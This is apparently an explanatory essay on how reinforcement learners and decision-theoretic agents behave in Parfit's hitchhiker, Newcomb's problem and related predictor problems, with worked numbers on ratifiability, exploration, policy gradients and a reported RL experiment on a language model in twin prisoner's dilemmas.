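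The learner who averages −90.1 does experiment. One day in ten he means to pay and gets a ride, so he cannot go on believing that the driver carries nobody. He also cannot reasonably believe that rides come at random, because they come on exactly the days when he means to pay. He keeps making his mistake despite this evidence because he records only two averages for acts in town, which cannot show that rides depend on what he means to do.

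In a later paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine argue that false beliefs that make a bad policy look good tend to correct themselves, because people adopt the policy and see it fail. False beliefs that make a good policy look bad can last much longer, because nobody tries the policy. The man who gave up on the station bakery after one bad loaf made this second kind of mistake. The hitchhiker seems to be a counterexample, because his lasting mistake is to overrate a bad policy, refusing to pay.

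One of their examples shows the difference. A peasant can eat his seed corn, which is worth 1 to him, or plant it and grow 4. A dictator then takes either the whole crop or 1 unit of it. Once the corn has grown, the dictator always does better by taking all of it, so he is in much the same position as the hitchhiker in town. Suppose he has committed to taking everything only in war years, which are half of all years. The peasant expects to keep 1.5 on average, so he plants, and the dictator averages 2.5. An econometrician then studies the accounts, finds that high taxes bring in 4 and low taxes 1, and recommends high taxes every year. If the dictator follows this advice, the peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero.

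Fudenberg and Levine expect the dictator to notice this and reverse the policy. A dictator who learned only action values would not, because with no corn in the fields he could not observe again what a high tax on a standing crop brings in, and his estimate would stay at 4. Their dictator recovers by looking at total revenue under the new policy. The hitchhiker could recover in the same way, but he attributes his losses to being at the roadside instead of to his policy.

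Patient people do not always discover that a belief is false either. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005), also by Fudenberg and Levine, discusses a law of Hammurabi under which an accused man leaps into the river. If he drowns, his accuser gets his house, and if he survives, the accuser is put to death. The law relies on a belief that the guilty are more likely to drown. An accuser could test this by accusing innocent people. But where there is little crime, people seldom get to accuse anyone, so they would rarely use what they learned. Even patient and rational accusers therefore do not experiment. A belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last as long, because a young person could test it at any time by committing a few crimes.

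A hitchhiker who spends most nights in the desert has a similar reason not to care what happens in town. His case is worse than the accusers' in one respect, because they can make false accusations deliberately, and some will make them by accident. The hitchhiker can never refuse to pay in town, even out of curiosity or carelessness, because the driver would foresee the refusal and leave him in the desert.

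### What an agent could conclude from never refusing

The man with the calendar can learn from more than his payments. Suppose he has marked two of the first twenty days, and the driver leaves him behind only on those two. If the driver left him at random on one day in ten, the chance of this exact pattern would be 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 1 in 670. A driver who foresees refusals would produce it every time. This is strong evidence, but an agent can use it only if its model of the world can represent a link between the marks and the driver's choices.

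An evidential reasoner, which treats its own acts and plans as evidence about everything else, can notice that it always pays when it reaches town and that it never gets there on days when it plans to refuse. It can conclude that someone is probably predicting it. That conclusion alone does not make it pay, because once it is in town it already knows that it got the ride. To benefit from knowing about the driver, it has to compare plans before he decides whether to give it a ride.

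AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has more trouble. It considers a vast class of computable environments, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and interact with it only in set ways. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons without supposing that the game is simulating him.

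For a man who reasoned like AIXI but kept to the calendar, the simplest model that fits his experience may be that the driver stays away on marked days. This model correctly predicts every night in the desert, but it attributes those nights to the date and so implies that he could safely refuse on any unmarked day. If he acted on that, the driver would leave him behind and he would have to look for another model. He could not find the exact model, because AIXI is harder to compute than any environment it considers, which excludes a driver who predicts AIXI perfectly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes this point about environments that contain another AIXI, and notes that theoretical results which assume the true environment is in the agent's class then no longer apply.

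AIXI can also fail to explore when nobody is predicting it. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a "dogmatic" prior, which makes the agent expect disaster if it departs from some policy, can stop it from exploring at all. The prior has this effect only while the policy earns more than some small minimum. Such a prior could therefore keep AIXI paying a kind driver forever, but it could not keep AIXI in the desert if a night there is the worst possible outcome.

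Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI, a variant that predicts its acts and observations together. It therefore treats its acts as evidence, much like the action-evidential agent of Everitt and colleagues. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of acts its predictions fail to converge on the truth, even in a world where each observation copies the act before it. But an adversary chooses those sequences, and joint AIXI might never produce them itself, so whether joint AIXI learns to behave well remains unknown. If its probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, it learns to predict any deterministic environment of the kind they consider. This result does not cover the hitchhiker's driver either, because those environments respond only to acts already taken.

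### Learning where to draw the arrow

In *ACDT*, Armstrong (2020) proposes a version of causal decision theory that can learn about predictors. A causal decision theorist draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, removes the arrows that lead into the decision, and picks the act with the best consequences. This removes any connection between the decision and an earlier prediction. An agent following ACDT removes the same arrows, but then considers adding new ones from its decision to anything else in the diagram, including past events. It uses the most accurate diagram to choose as a causal decision theorist would. It takes no view on whether an added arrow represents backward causation or a predictor. After trying both options in Newcomb's problem a few times, it finds that adding an arrow from its decision to the prediction improves its forecasts, so it takes one box.

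The agent can also learn which arrows to leave out. In a problem known as XOR blackmail, a woman hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether it does sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she will not. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying after getting the letter is a sign that the house is sound. An agent following ACDT that has met enough similar cases learns that its decision affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites, so it refuses to pay.

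Armstrong says that ACDT also learns the right diagram for Parfit's hitchhiker and pays. With a perfect driver, whether it learns the diagram depends on what the agent counts as its decision. If the decision is the act in town, the agent only ever sees payments, so it cannot learn whether refusing is linked to the prediction. Watching other hitchhikers would not help, because the driver carries only those who pay. If the decision is the policy, every night in the desert counts as a trial of refusing, and the twenty days above are already strong evidence for the arrow. Armstrong suggests treating the policy as the decision in a different problem, in which a predictor rewards people for what they would have done if a coin had landed the other way.

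Even with the arrow in place, the agent has no reason to pay if it treats the ride as settled once it is in town. Armstrong also concedes that ACDT needs quite a few examples before it accepts an unusual diagram, though better priors would speed up its learning.

### Whether only a badly built agent gets stuck

One could object that the problem lies with the agent and has little to do with the driver. Suppose a coin always lands tails, and someone who doesn't know this can win $1,000 by betting on heads or $1 by betting on tails. He bets on heads at first, then switches to tails after losing a few times. A sensible hitchhiker would likewise notice that planning to refuse to pay always ends with a night in the desert, and would plan to pay instead.

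This is true of a learner who assigns values to plans. Suppose his values for "plan to pay today" and "plan to refuse today" both start at 0. One night in the desert lowers the value of planning to refuse to −100, and one paid ride lowers the value of planning to pay to −1. He has learned to pay after two rounds, and the high starting values have helped him, as they do at the bakeries. He could also draw his plan at random each morning, with neither plan ever certain, and adjust the probabilities as results come in. The driver would foresee each plan and respond to it, and the man would see what the driver did.

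The comparison with the coin does not hold for the learner who assigns values to acts in town. The gambler sees his bet on heads lose, but this learner never gets to carry out the act he favours. His method is reasonable and reliably finds the better bakery, but more exploration would not help him learn to pay. If he tried the other act on two days in ten instead of one, his average would rise to −80.2, but only because he would pay more often by accident. His estimates would be no closer to favouring payment.

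Valuing plans also requires that a plan stay fixed once it is made. The gambler's bet does, but a man who plans in the morning to pay can still change his mind at the cash machine, and a driver who predicts his actions will foresee that too.

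## Learners that value single acts

Unlike an act-reading driver, a driver who knows only the man's probabilities cannot ensure that he never refuses to pay in town. If the man refuses with probability one in ten, this driver still carries him on nine days in ten, and on some of those days the man keeps his money. He can therefore try both acts, as standard reinforcement learning methods require. Bell and colleagues studied what such methods learn when rewards depend on the policy. Their results imply that the man can learn accurate values for both acts and be left in the desert as a result.

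### How the learner chooses

Q-learning is a widely used method of this kind. The learner keeps a table with one number, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each act *a* in each state *s*. The number estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the learner takes that act there. After each step, the learner forms a fresh estimate from the reward *r* it has just received and the value of the best act in the next state *s*′. It then moves the old estimate a fraction λ of the way toward the fresh one:

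*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − λ) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + λ [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum is over the acts *a*′ available in *s*′. The fraction λ is the learning rate. If γ is 0 and λ is 1/*n* on the *n*th try, this is the averaging rule that the man used for the bakeries.

The learner also needs a rule for choosing acts from these values, such as epsilon-greedy choice. Another common rule, softmax choice, gives each act a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/τ), where τ is the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost at random, and at a low one it nearly always takes the act it values most. A man in town who values paying at −1 and refusing at 0 pays with probability 0.475 when τ is 10, 0.27 when τ is 1, and less than 1 in 20,000 when τ is 0.1. Softmax learners usually start with a high temperature and lower it over time, as epsilon-greedy learners do with ε.

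The main theorem assumes that a learner is greedy in the limit, meaning that it eventually almost always takes an act it values most. It also assumes that the learner's values are accurate in the limit, meaning that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. Bell and colleagues show that Q-learning and two close relatives meet the second condition in any continuous process, provided that they try every act in every state infinitely often and use suitable learning rates.

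### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is the best available to an agent following that policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. Suppose the learner settled on a policy that regularly took an inferior act. Its estimates would approach the true values, so it would come to rank the better act higher. Because it is greedy in the limit, it would then shift toward the better act, so it would not have settled.

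The term "ratifiable" comes from ratificationism, the doctrine in philosophical decision theory that, roughly, a rational agent must choose acts that still look best once it takes its own decision into account. Philosophers often need a theory of causation to separate a decision from the act it selects. A Newcomblike decision process already separates them, because the policy is the decision and the agent draws its act from that policy. Philosophers disagree about whether rational decisions must be ratifiable, but the theorem applies to these learners either way.

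In Newcomb's problem with a probability-reading predictor, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing under every policy, so always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy. It earns 5 a round, while always one-boxing would earn 10. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy.

Some problems have several ratifiable policies. Suppose an agent picks *a* or *b*, and an opponent picks independently using the same probabilities. Each gets 2 if both pick *a*, 1 if both pick *b*, and nothing if they differ. The ratifiable policies are always picking *a*, always picking *b*, and picking *a* with probability 1/3. A learner that settles on *b* gets half of what it would get by always picking *a*. Experimenting with *a* only reinforces its choice, because *a* gets nothing against an opponent who always picks *b*.

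Every continuous process has at least one ratifiable policy. The case with one state and two acts shows why. Let *p* be the probability of the first act, and let *d*(*p*) be how much more it earns than the second. If *d*(1) is zero or positive, always taking the first act is ratifiable. If *d*(0) is zero or negative, always taking the second act is ratifiable. Otherwise *d* is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so by continuity it equals zero at some *p* in between. The two acts earn the same there, so taking the first act with that probability is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to extend the result to processes with more states and acts.

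The argument fails if *d* can jump past zero. Suppose Death went to Damascus whenever the agent was at least 50% likely to stay there, and to Aleppo otherwise. Every policy would then sometimes send the agent to the city where Death was waiting, so no policy would be ratifiable.

### The hitchhiker who explores

Let *W* be the value of being at the roadside under the man's policy. Both acts in town lead back to the roadside, so paying is worth −1 + γ*W* and refusing is worth γ*W*.

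Even a patient man values refusing above paying by exactly 1, whatever his policy. With γ = 0.9, *W* is about −4.7 for a man who always pays, so paying is worth −5.3 and refusing −4.3. For a man who always refuses, *W* is −1,000, so paying is worth −901 and refusing −900. Nights in the desert lower both values by the same amount, because the driver responds to the man's policy and not to what he did yesterday. As long as the man keeps exploring, refusing is therefore the only policy he can settle on.

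The change can happen quickly. Take the earlier man who values refusing at −50 and paying at −1, and tries the other act one time in ten, with γ set to 0 for simplicity. He went on paying forever when the driver foresaw every act. The new driver knows only that he pays with probability 0.9. The man reaches town on 90% of days and refuses on 10% of those visits, so about once every eleven days he refuses and gets 0. If he averages his rewards, the first refusal changes his estimate for refusing from −50 to 0. Refusing now looks better than paying, so he pays only one time in ten, and his average daily reward drops from −10.81 to −90.01. The same change took about 1,000 days with a driver who predicted each act with 99% accuracy.

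A fixed learning rate slows this but does not prevent it. If λ is 0.1, the man needs 38 refusals before he values refusing above −1, which takes about 420 days. After that, each refusal in town confirms that refusing is worth 0, and each experiment with paying confirms that paying costs 1. He also gets to town much less often, so he has fewer chances to try anything else.

A softmax learner with the correct values of −1 and 0 does worse as the temperature falls and he follows those values more closely. He averages −52.7 a round at a temperature of 10, −73.2 at 1, and almost −100 at 0.1. If he ignored the values and tossed a coin at the cash machine, he would average −50.25.

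### When exploration stops

The man could have kept paying if he had stopped exploring in time. Bell and colleagues also consider learners whose estimates need to become accurate only for acts they take infinitely often. If such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be weakly ratifiable, meaning that all the acts it takes in a given state are equally good, though an act it never takes may be better. They call the earlier condition, which compares every available act, strong ratifiability. Any policy that always takes the same act in a given state is weakly ratifiable, including always paying the driver and always taking one box.

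How fast the man reduces his exploration can determine whether he keeps paying. Suppose he pays on day 1 and still values refusing at −50. From day 2 onward, he tries the other act with probability 1/*t*² on day *t*. These probabilities have a finite sum, and he has about a 55% chance of never refusing in town, in which case he keeps paying and his average approaches −1. If he uses 1/*t* instead, the sum grows without limit, so he is certain to refuse at some point and then learn to prefer refusing.

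Stopping early preserves whatever habit the learner has at the time. A man who had started by refusing to pay would keep refusing, and a man in the habit of paying would still pay a driver who would have rescued him anyway. Weak ratifiability therefore permits good policies but gives the learner no reason to choose them.

It also excludes some good policies. In an example by Bell and colleagues, an agent takes the first of two acts with probability *p*. The second act earns −100(*p* − 1/2)², and the first earns 1 more. The best policy has *p* = 0.505 and averages about 0.5. But a learner that keeps taking both acts will eventually learn that the first is better, so it cannot settle on this policy. A learner can settle only on always taking the first act, which earns −24, or always taking the second, which earns −25.

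### Policies that never settle

A learner may never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy chooses each city with equal probability. Once ε is small, an epsilon-greedy learner always strongly favours one city, so it can never settle if it keeps exploring.

Softmax learners can mix acts in any proportion, and they often find the ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues tested them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which an agent who meets Death in Aleppo earns 5 instead of 0. If the agent goes to Aleppo with probability *x*, then going there earns 10 − 5*x* on average and staying in Damascus earns 10*x*. These averages are equal when *x* is 2/3. This is the only ratifiable policy and the best one, and it earns about 6.67 a round.

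The temperature on the *n*th step was *n*^(−*k*), so a larger exponent *k* means faster cooling. Bell and colleagues ran the learner 20,000 times for each value of *k*, at intervals of 0.025. They counted how often it valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 steps, since a learner that always went to Aleppo would value it at 5. Learners that cooled slowly enough reliably reached the mixed policy. The plot of success rate against *k* had a kink at 0.5, so they made 510,000 more runs for each value between 0.5 and 0.55, at intervals of 0.005. They concluded that the kink was real, though this is an experimental observation and not a theorem.

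Slow cooling does not always help. In the Repellor Problem, a softmax learner cannot converge however slowly it cools. There are three acts, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, arranged in a cycle so that *a*₁ follows *a*₃. Write π(*a*) for the probability of an act. The average reward for each act *a*ᵢ is the probability of the next act in the cycle, plus a bonus of

4 × 13³ × π(*a*ᵢ) × (π(*a*₁) − 1/4)(π(*a*₂) − 1/4)(π(*a*₃) − 1/4).

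The bonus applies only while all three probabilities are at least 1/4. The only ratifiable policy is to take each act with probability 1/3. Near that policy, raising an act's probability by one percentage point raises its own reward by about 0.05, but raises the reward of the act before it in the cycle by only 0.01. If the learner happens to take one act slightly more often, that act looks better than the others, so the learner takes it even more often. Without the bonus, each act is best when the next one in the cycle is common, so the learner cannot settle far from the ratifiable policy either.

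Bell and colleagues prove that a learner almost surely never converges in this problem if it explores infinitely often, uses the same learning rate for every act, and responds more and more sharply to small differences in value. A softmax learner does this as its temperature approaches zero. The theorem also requires the rewards to vary randomly so that the estimates never tie exactly.

They suspect that a much more ordinary problem has the same effect. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the learner earns 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss, and its opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. Playing each move one time in three is the only ratifiable policy. It averages −3, the worst of any policy, because it makes draws as rare as possible. Always playing rock would average 0, since every game would be a draw, but the learner would then find that paper earns 1.

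Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that slow-cooling softmax learners do not converge in this game. Five simulated runs support the conjecture. They also believe, again without proof, that an epsilon-greedy learner's long-run frequencies of rock, paper and scissors never settle. In five runs with ε set to 0.01, the learner swung from one move to another over longer and longer periods.

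Game theorists have found similar behaviour in fictitious play, in which players respond to how often their opponents have made each move. As Bell and colleagues point out, fictitious play can converge only to a Nash equilibrium, and in some games it does not converge at all. They also found that some learners that value single acts do learn the best policy in ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their probabilities, which is to play each move equally often.

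### Two claims about Newcomb's problem

Kosoy expects any reinforcement learning algorithm to take one box in the repeated Newcomb problem. Bell and colleagues prove that the learners they study can settle only on taking both boxes. The two claims do not conflict, because they concern different predictors.

Kosoy's claim applies to a predictor that foresees the act. One-boxing then always earns 10 and two-boxing always earns 5, so trying each once shows which is better. If the predictor foresees the act with accuracy *a*, one-boxing earns 10*a* on average and two-boxing earns 15 − 10*a*, so one-boxing is better when *a* exceeds 0.75. The theorem by Bell and colleagues also covers this case, but here one-boxing is ratifiable. Kosoy treated a predictor that responds to probabilities as a separate, harder variant, because an agent cannot easily discover such a response from experience.

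*Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) supports the first claim with experiments on a simulated underwater robot. The robot had to decide whether to repair a leaking oil well while another robot or a person decided about a second leak. The other party's choice matched the robot's with a fixed probability. Apart from the units, the rewards are the same as in the Newcomb problem above, and repairing corresponds to taking one box. An epsilon-greedy learner using SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, made 10,000 choices in each of 50 runs. It learned to repair when the probability of a match was high and not to repair when it was near zero. Near 0.75, where the two acts are equally good, it chose at random. Meyer and colleagues concluded that unmodified reinforcement learning maximises expected utility in this problem. That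 is correct for the predictor they simulated, whose accuracy did not depend on the robot's policy.

If the predictor reads only probabilities, no learner that keeps exploring can settle on one-boxing, though it may still one-box most of the time. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner has averaged its rewards over many rounds of one-boxing, so that it values one-boxing at about 10, and now explores very rarely. When it tries two-boxing, the opaque box is almost certainly full and it earns 15. The learner then switches to two-boxing, but the predictor responds by leaving the box empty, so the learner earns only 5. Once it has received about as many 5s as 15s, its average for two-boxing is back near 10 and it returns to one-boxing. As exploration becomes rarer, these runs of two-boxing take up a smaller and smaller share of the rounds, and the learner's average reward approaches 10.

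A learner that starts by two-boxing does not get this benefit. It earns 5 a round, and when it tries one-boxing the opaque box is almost always empty, so it settles on two-boxing, as the theorem allows. Bell and colleagues also show that if the frequencies of a learner's acts converge, all acts with a limiting frequency above zero must earn the same when taken constantly. Constant one-boxing earns 10 and constant two-boxing earns 5, so the learner cannot settle into an even split or any other lasting mix of the two.

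The theorems cover learners that estimate values, but some training methods instead make an act more likely whenever it scores above average. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) describes using such a method to train a language model, Kimi K2.6, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the other loses 1. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt's score was its average payoff against the other 15, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group average.

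If the model cooperates 90% of the time, cooperating earns 0.8 on average and defecting earns 1.8. Defecting earns 1 more at every rate of cooperation, so training pushes the model to defect, although always cooperating would earn more than always defecting. The model's average reward fell during training. A commenter on the post described the same effect in a Newcomb problem with reward 10*p* − *x*, where *x* is 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. Every attempt in a group comes from the same model and has the same *p*, so comparing attempts within the group rewards two-boxing, even though this lowers *p* over time.

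After the training, the model was also 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* presents this as a first demonstration in a deliberately simple setting, and does not estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

### Why the hitchhiker has a harder problem

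A learner that values single acts does worse in Parfit's hitchhiker than in Newcomb's problem, whichever kind of predictor it faces. In the table, the learner keeps exploring and an act-reading predictor never errs.

| Problem | Predictor reads the act | Predictor reads the probability *p* of one-boxing or paying |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One-boxing earns 10 and two-boxing earns 5. The learner takes one box. | One-boxing earns 10*p* and two-boxing earns 10*p* + 5. The learner can settle only on two-boxing. |
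| Hitchhiker in town | Paying earns −1 and refusing never happens. The outcome depends on the starting values. | Paying earns −1 and refusing earns 0. The learner can settle only on refusing. |

In both Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker, the predictor moves first. Newcomb's agent chooses before it sees what is in the opaque box, so if it finds the box empty, it lowers the value it assigns to the act it has just taken. The hitchhiker's loss comes at the roadside, before he can pay or refuse, so it doesn't change how he values paying relative to refusing once he is in town.

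For the same reason, the hitchhiker with γ = 0 lacks the correction that can bring a Newcomb learner back to one-boxing. The Newcomb learner's reward soon drops from 15 to 5 after it switches to two-boxing. If the hitchhiker switches to refusing, he gets fewer rides, but refusing still earns 0 whenever he reaches town.

Now suppose he chooses at the roadside, before the driver decides, and treats the reward for the whole round as the result of that choice. With a perfect act-reading driver, he learns to pay, like the man who assigned values to plans. With a probability-reading driver, choosing to refuse still earns slightly more under any given policy, so he cannot settle on paying if he keeps exploring. But if he chooses to refuse and is left in the desert, that night now lowers the value he assigns to refusing. If he averages his rewards, one such night cancels the gain from about a hundred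 successful refusals. He can therefore pay most of the time without ever settling, like the Newcomb learner.

Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent poses the same difficulty as Parfit's hitchhiker. The learner now keeps separate action values for when it sees the million and when it doesn't. When it sees the million, taking both boxes earns 15 and taking one earns 10. If the predictor reads the learner's action probabilities, a learner that keeps two-boxing sees the million less often, but two-boxing still earns 15 each time the million is there.

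## Learners that value whole policies

A learner can avoid the hitchhiker's difficulty by tracking its average reward for each policy instead of each act. The man follows "always pay" for some rounds and averages his rewards over all of them, including those in which he is left in the desert. He then does the same for "always refuse" and keeps the policy with the higher average. Each average estimates the value of a policy, including the effect of the driver's response, so the man does not need to suspect that anyone is predicting him.

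### How many rounds it takes

With a perfect driver, two rounds are enough, as they were for the man who assigned values to plans. It makes no difference whether the driver reads acts or probabilities, because both policies are deterministic.

If the driver makes mistakes, a single round of each policy can mislead the learner about which is better. The last column below gives the number of rounds of each policy needed for paying to do better than not paying at least 95% of the time.

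| Driver's accuracy | Average for always paying | Average for always refusing | Rounds of each policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1 | −100 | 1 |
| 99% | −1.99 | −99 | 1 |
| 90% | −10.9 | −90 | 3 |
| 60% | −40.6 | −60 | about 40 |
| 51% | −49.51 | −51 | about 6,000 |

When many rounds are needed, the number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the difference between the two averages, so if the difference is halved, learning takes about four times as many rounds.

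The man can find only the best of the policies he tries. If the driver offers a ride to anyone who pays at least half the time, the best policy is to pay exactly half the time, but the man will miss it if he compares only "always pay" and "never pay". He could also try paying with probability 0.1, 0.2 and so on, but he would then need more trials.

### Repeating what has worked

Decision theorists disagree about what would have happened had an agent chosen differently, and no experiment can settle this directly. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, points out that an agent in a Newcomb-like problem can still follow a simple learning rule, often called the law of effect, and choose whichever action was followed by high rewards in similar problems before. Following this rule leads to evidential decision theory.

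Oesterheld calls the proof trivial. Suppose an agent meets the same problem many times, sometimes chooses act *a*, and averages its rewards over the rounds in which it chose *a*. As the rounds accumulate, this average approaches E[*R* | *a*], the expected reward given that the agent chooses *a*. Taking the act with the highest average therefore means taking the act with the highest E[*R* | *a*], which is what evidential decision theory recommends. A reward counts equally in the average whether the act caused it or merely tended to accompany it.

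This reasoning assumes that the chances stay the same from round to round, but a probability-reading predictor changes its forecasts as the agent's habits change.

The rule also doesn't specify whether the learner should evaluate single actions or whole policies. A hitchhiker who averages his results over his visits to town learns to refuse to pay, as an evidential reasoner would, but one who averages over whole rounds, grouped by the policy he was following, learns to pay.

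The source of the rewards also matters. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent whose reward comes from an overseer who calculates the expected utility of the chosen act, so the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. If the overseer reasons causally and scores one-boxing and two-boxing against the same estimate of what the opaque box holds, two-boxing always scores higher. An agent that repeats what has scored well will then take both boxes, even if one-boxers end up with more money.

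### Selection between types

A population can compare policies even if none of its members learns. In *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem*, Albert and Heiner (2001) randomly match predictors from one population with the people they predict from another. The people being predicted are of two types. One type follows what Albert and Heiner call the Backtracking Principle, taking its own predictability into account when calculating expected utility, and takes one box. The other follows the Disconnection Principle, ignoring its predictability, and takes both boxes. The predictors can observe a person's type.

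Albert and Heiner find that evolution favours one-boxers. With the payoffs used earlier, one-boxers win 10 and two-boxers win 5. If each type reproduces in proportion to its winnings, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers doubles every generation, so one-boxers who start as 1% of the population are in the majority after seven generations. Albert and Heiner also give an explicit causal analysis to show that the result needs no unusual assumptions about causation.

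The result depends on the predictors recognising the types. A mutant that looked like a one-boxer but took both boxes would win 15, and its descendants would spread until the predictors learned to spot them.

### What policy trials cost

The first drawback of valuing whole policies is that there are so many of them. An agent with two acts in each of *n* situations has 2ⁿ deterministic policies, which is 1,024 for ten situations and more than a billion for thirty. A table of action values for thirty situations has only 60 entries. Policies that depend on the past are more numerous still. Over five rounds that can each end in one of two ways, an agent could start a round with any of 31 histories, which allows more than two billion policies.

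The man can often avoid this explosion. Suppose he meets thirty drivers, and each driver's choice depends only on how the man would treat that driver. He can then test paying and refusing separately with each one, which takes sixty trials. If the drivers tell each other how he treats them, his treatment of one affects what the others do, and separate tests no longer give the right answer.

He must also hold each policy long enough for the driver to respond. Suppose the driver reads the man's policy on the first day of each 30-day month and acts on that reading until the next. The man has been paying, and on the 16th he begins a 20-day trial of refusing to pay. He rides free for 15 days, and the driver leaves him behind for the last five, so he averages −25. He then returns to a policy of paying for 20 days, but the driver is still acting on the old reading and never picks him up. His average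 for paying is −100, and he concludes that refusing is better.

Longer trials correct the mistake. With 60 days for each policy, starting again on the 16th, refusing averages −75 and paying averages −25.75. If he also discards the first 30 days of each trial, he gets the true values of −100 and −1. But to choose these lengths, he has to know or guess how slowly the driver responds.

Another danger is that a common cause may affect both the man's policy and his reward. Suppose the driver goes out only on hot days, which are half of all days, and picks up everyone he meets. Heat also makes the man feel generous, so he plans to pay on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones. He averages −20.8 on days when he plans to pay and −80 on days when he plans to refuse. Paying looks much better, although his plan has no effect on whether the driver picks him up.

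If the man tosses a coin to decide which policy to follow, his choice no longer depends on the weather. Paying then averages −50.5 and refusing averages −50, so he correctly learns to keep his money. If the driver reads probabilities, the man must toss the coin before the driver reads him, because the driver can't see the result of a later toss.

Another remedy is for the man to notice his own mood. If he already knows that he feels generous, he learns nothing more about the weather from planning to pay. This is the idea behind the "tickle" defence of evidential decision theory, which holds that sophisticated agents can break correlations between their acts and the state of the world by examining their own beliefs and desires. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that this works in Newcomb's problem for some processes of deliberation, so that evidential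 and causal reasoners would give the same advice.

For the hitchhiker, this remedy can remove a useful correlation along with a misleading one. Suppose the driver does predict whether the man will pay, using the man's mood. If the man compares paying with refusing only among days when he felt the same, his choice no longer gives any information about whether he gets a ride, and refusing looks better by 1 whenever he reaches town. If he instead chooses his policy in advance by a coin toss, the policy stays correlated with the driver's prediction, provided the driver can tell which policy the toss chose.

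### Why policy gradients point the wrong way

Policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning adjust the policy directly instead of choosing by action values. They estimate how a small change to the policy would affect the average reward, then move the policy in the direction that seems to improve it. The usual estimate leaves out the predictor's response to the change, so it doesn't capture the value of the whole policy.

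If a man pays with probability *p* = 0.5 and the driver reads that probability, the slope of the policy value *V*(*p*) is 100 − 2*p* = 99, so the man should pay more often.

The usual method estimates the slope from experience. It multiplies each reward by a score, which is the rate at which raising *p* would increase the probability of the act he took, divided by that probability. The score is 1/*p* = 2 for paying and −1/(1 − *p*) = −2 for refusing. A night in the desert gets a score of 0, because the man took no act whose probability depends on *p*. He pays in town on a quarter of days, refuses in town on a quarter, and spends the rest in the desert, so the estimate averages

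0.25 × (−1) × 2 + 0.25 × 0 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−100) × 0 = −0.5.

The method therefore moves him toward paying less often. It leaves out the effect of *p* on the driver's offers. If the driver offers a ride with probability *q*, the average reward is −*qp* − 100(1 − *q*). With *q* fixed, raising *p* changes the reward at the rate −*q*, which is −0.5. But this driver sets *q* equal to *p*, so raising *p* also raises *q*, which adds 100 − *p* = 99.5 to the rate. The total is +99.

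In an ordinary Markov decision process, the policy affects outcomes only through the acts it selects, so there is no second effect and the usual estimate is correct. The estimate is also correct for a perfect act-reading driver if the man makes one choice per round and credits the whole round to that choice. Paying then yields −1 and refusing yields −100, so the estimate is +99.

More data does not correct the estimate when the driver reads probabilities. The estimated slope approaches −*p*, which is negative at every *p* above zero, while the true slope never falls below 98. The man drifts towards refusing as he follows the estimate. Training that compares a language model's attempts with one another, as in the experiment with Kimi K2.6, leaves out the same effect.

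Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, describe a similar omission in their own learner. Its predictive model determines its policy, and the policy affects which games it plays. Those games become the model's training data, but each update treats the data as fixed. They prove that, under continuity conditions, there is a point where such updates stop. At that point, no small change to the model would improve its predictions of the games it now produces, but a different policy might still earn more.

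### Perturbing the policy or predicting its value

A learner can find the true slope by changing its policy and observing how its average payoff changes. Suppose the man pays with probability 0.55 for a time and then with probability 0.45. The driver responds to each probability, so the man averages −45.30 in the first period and −55.20 in the second. Dividing the difference of 9.9 by the 0.1 change in probability gives a slope of 99.

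The rewards in a single round vary much more than these averages do, so he needs about 135 rounds at each setting to be 95% sure of getting the direction right. With settings of 0.51 and 0.49, he needs about 3,400. Comparing always paying with always refusing takes one round of each, because the effect of a larger change in policy is easier to distinguish from the noise.

Evolution strategies apply this idea to policies with many adjustable numbers. The learner makes several copies of its policy, randomly changes each one, and runs every copy for a while. It then moves the original towards the changes that earned the most. As with the coin, each copy must be fixed before the predictor reads it.

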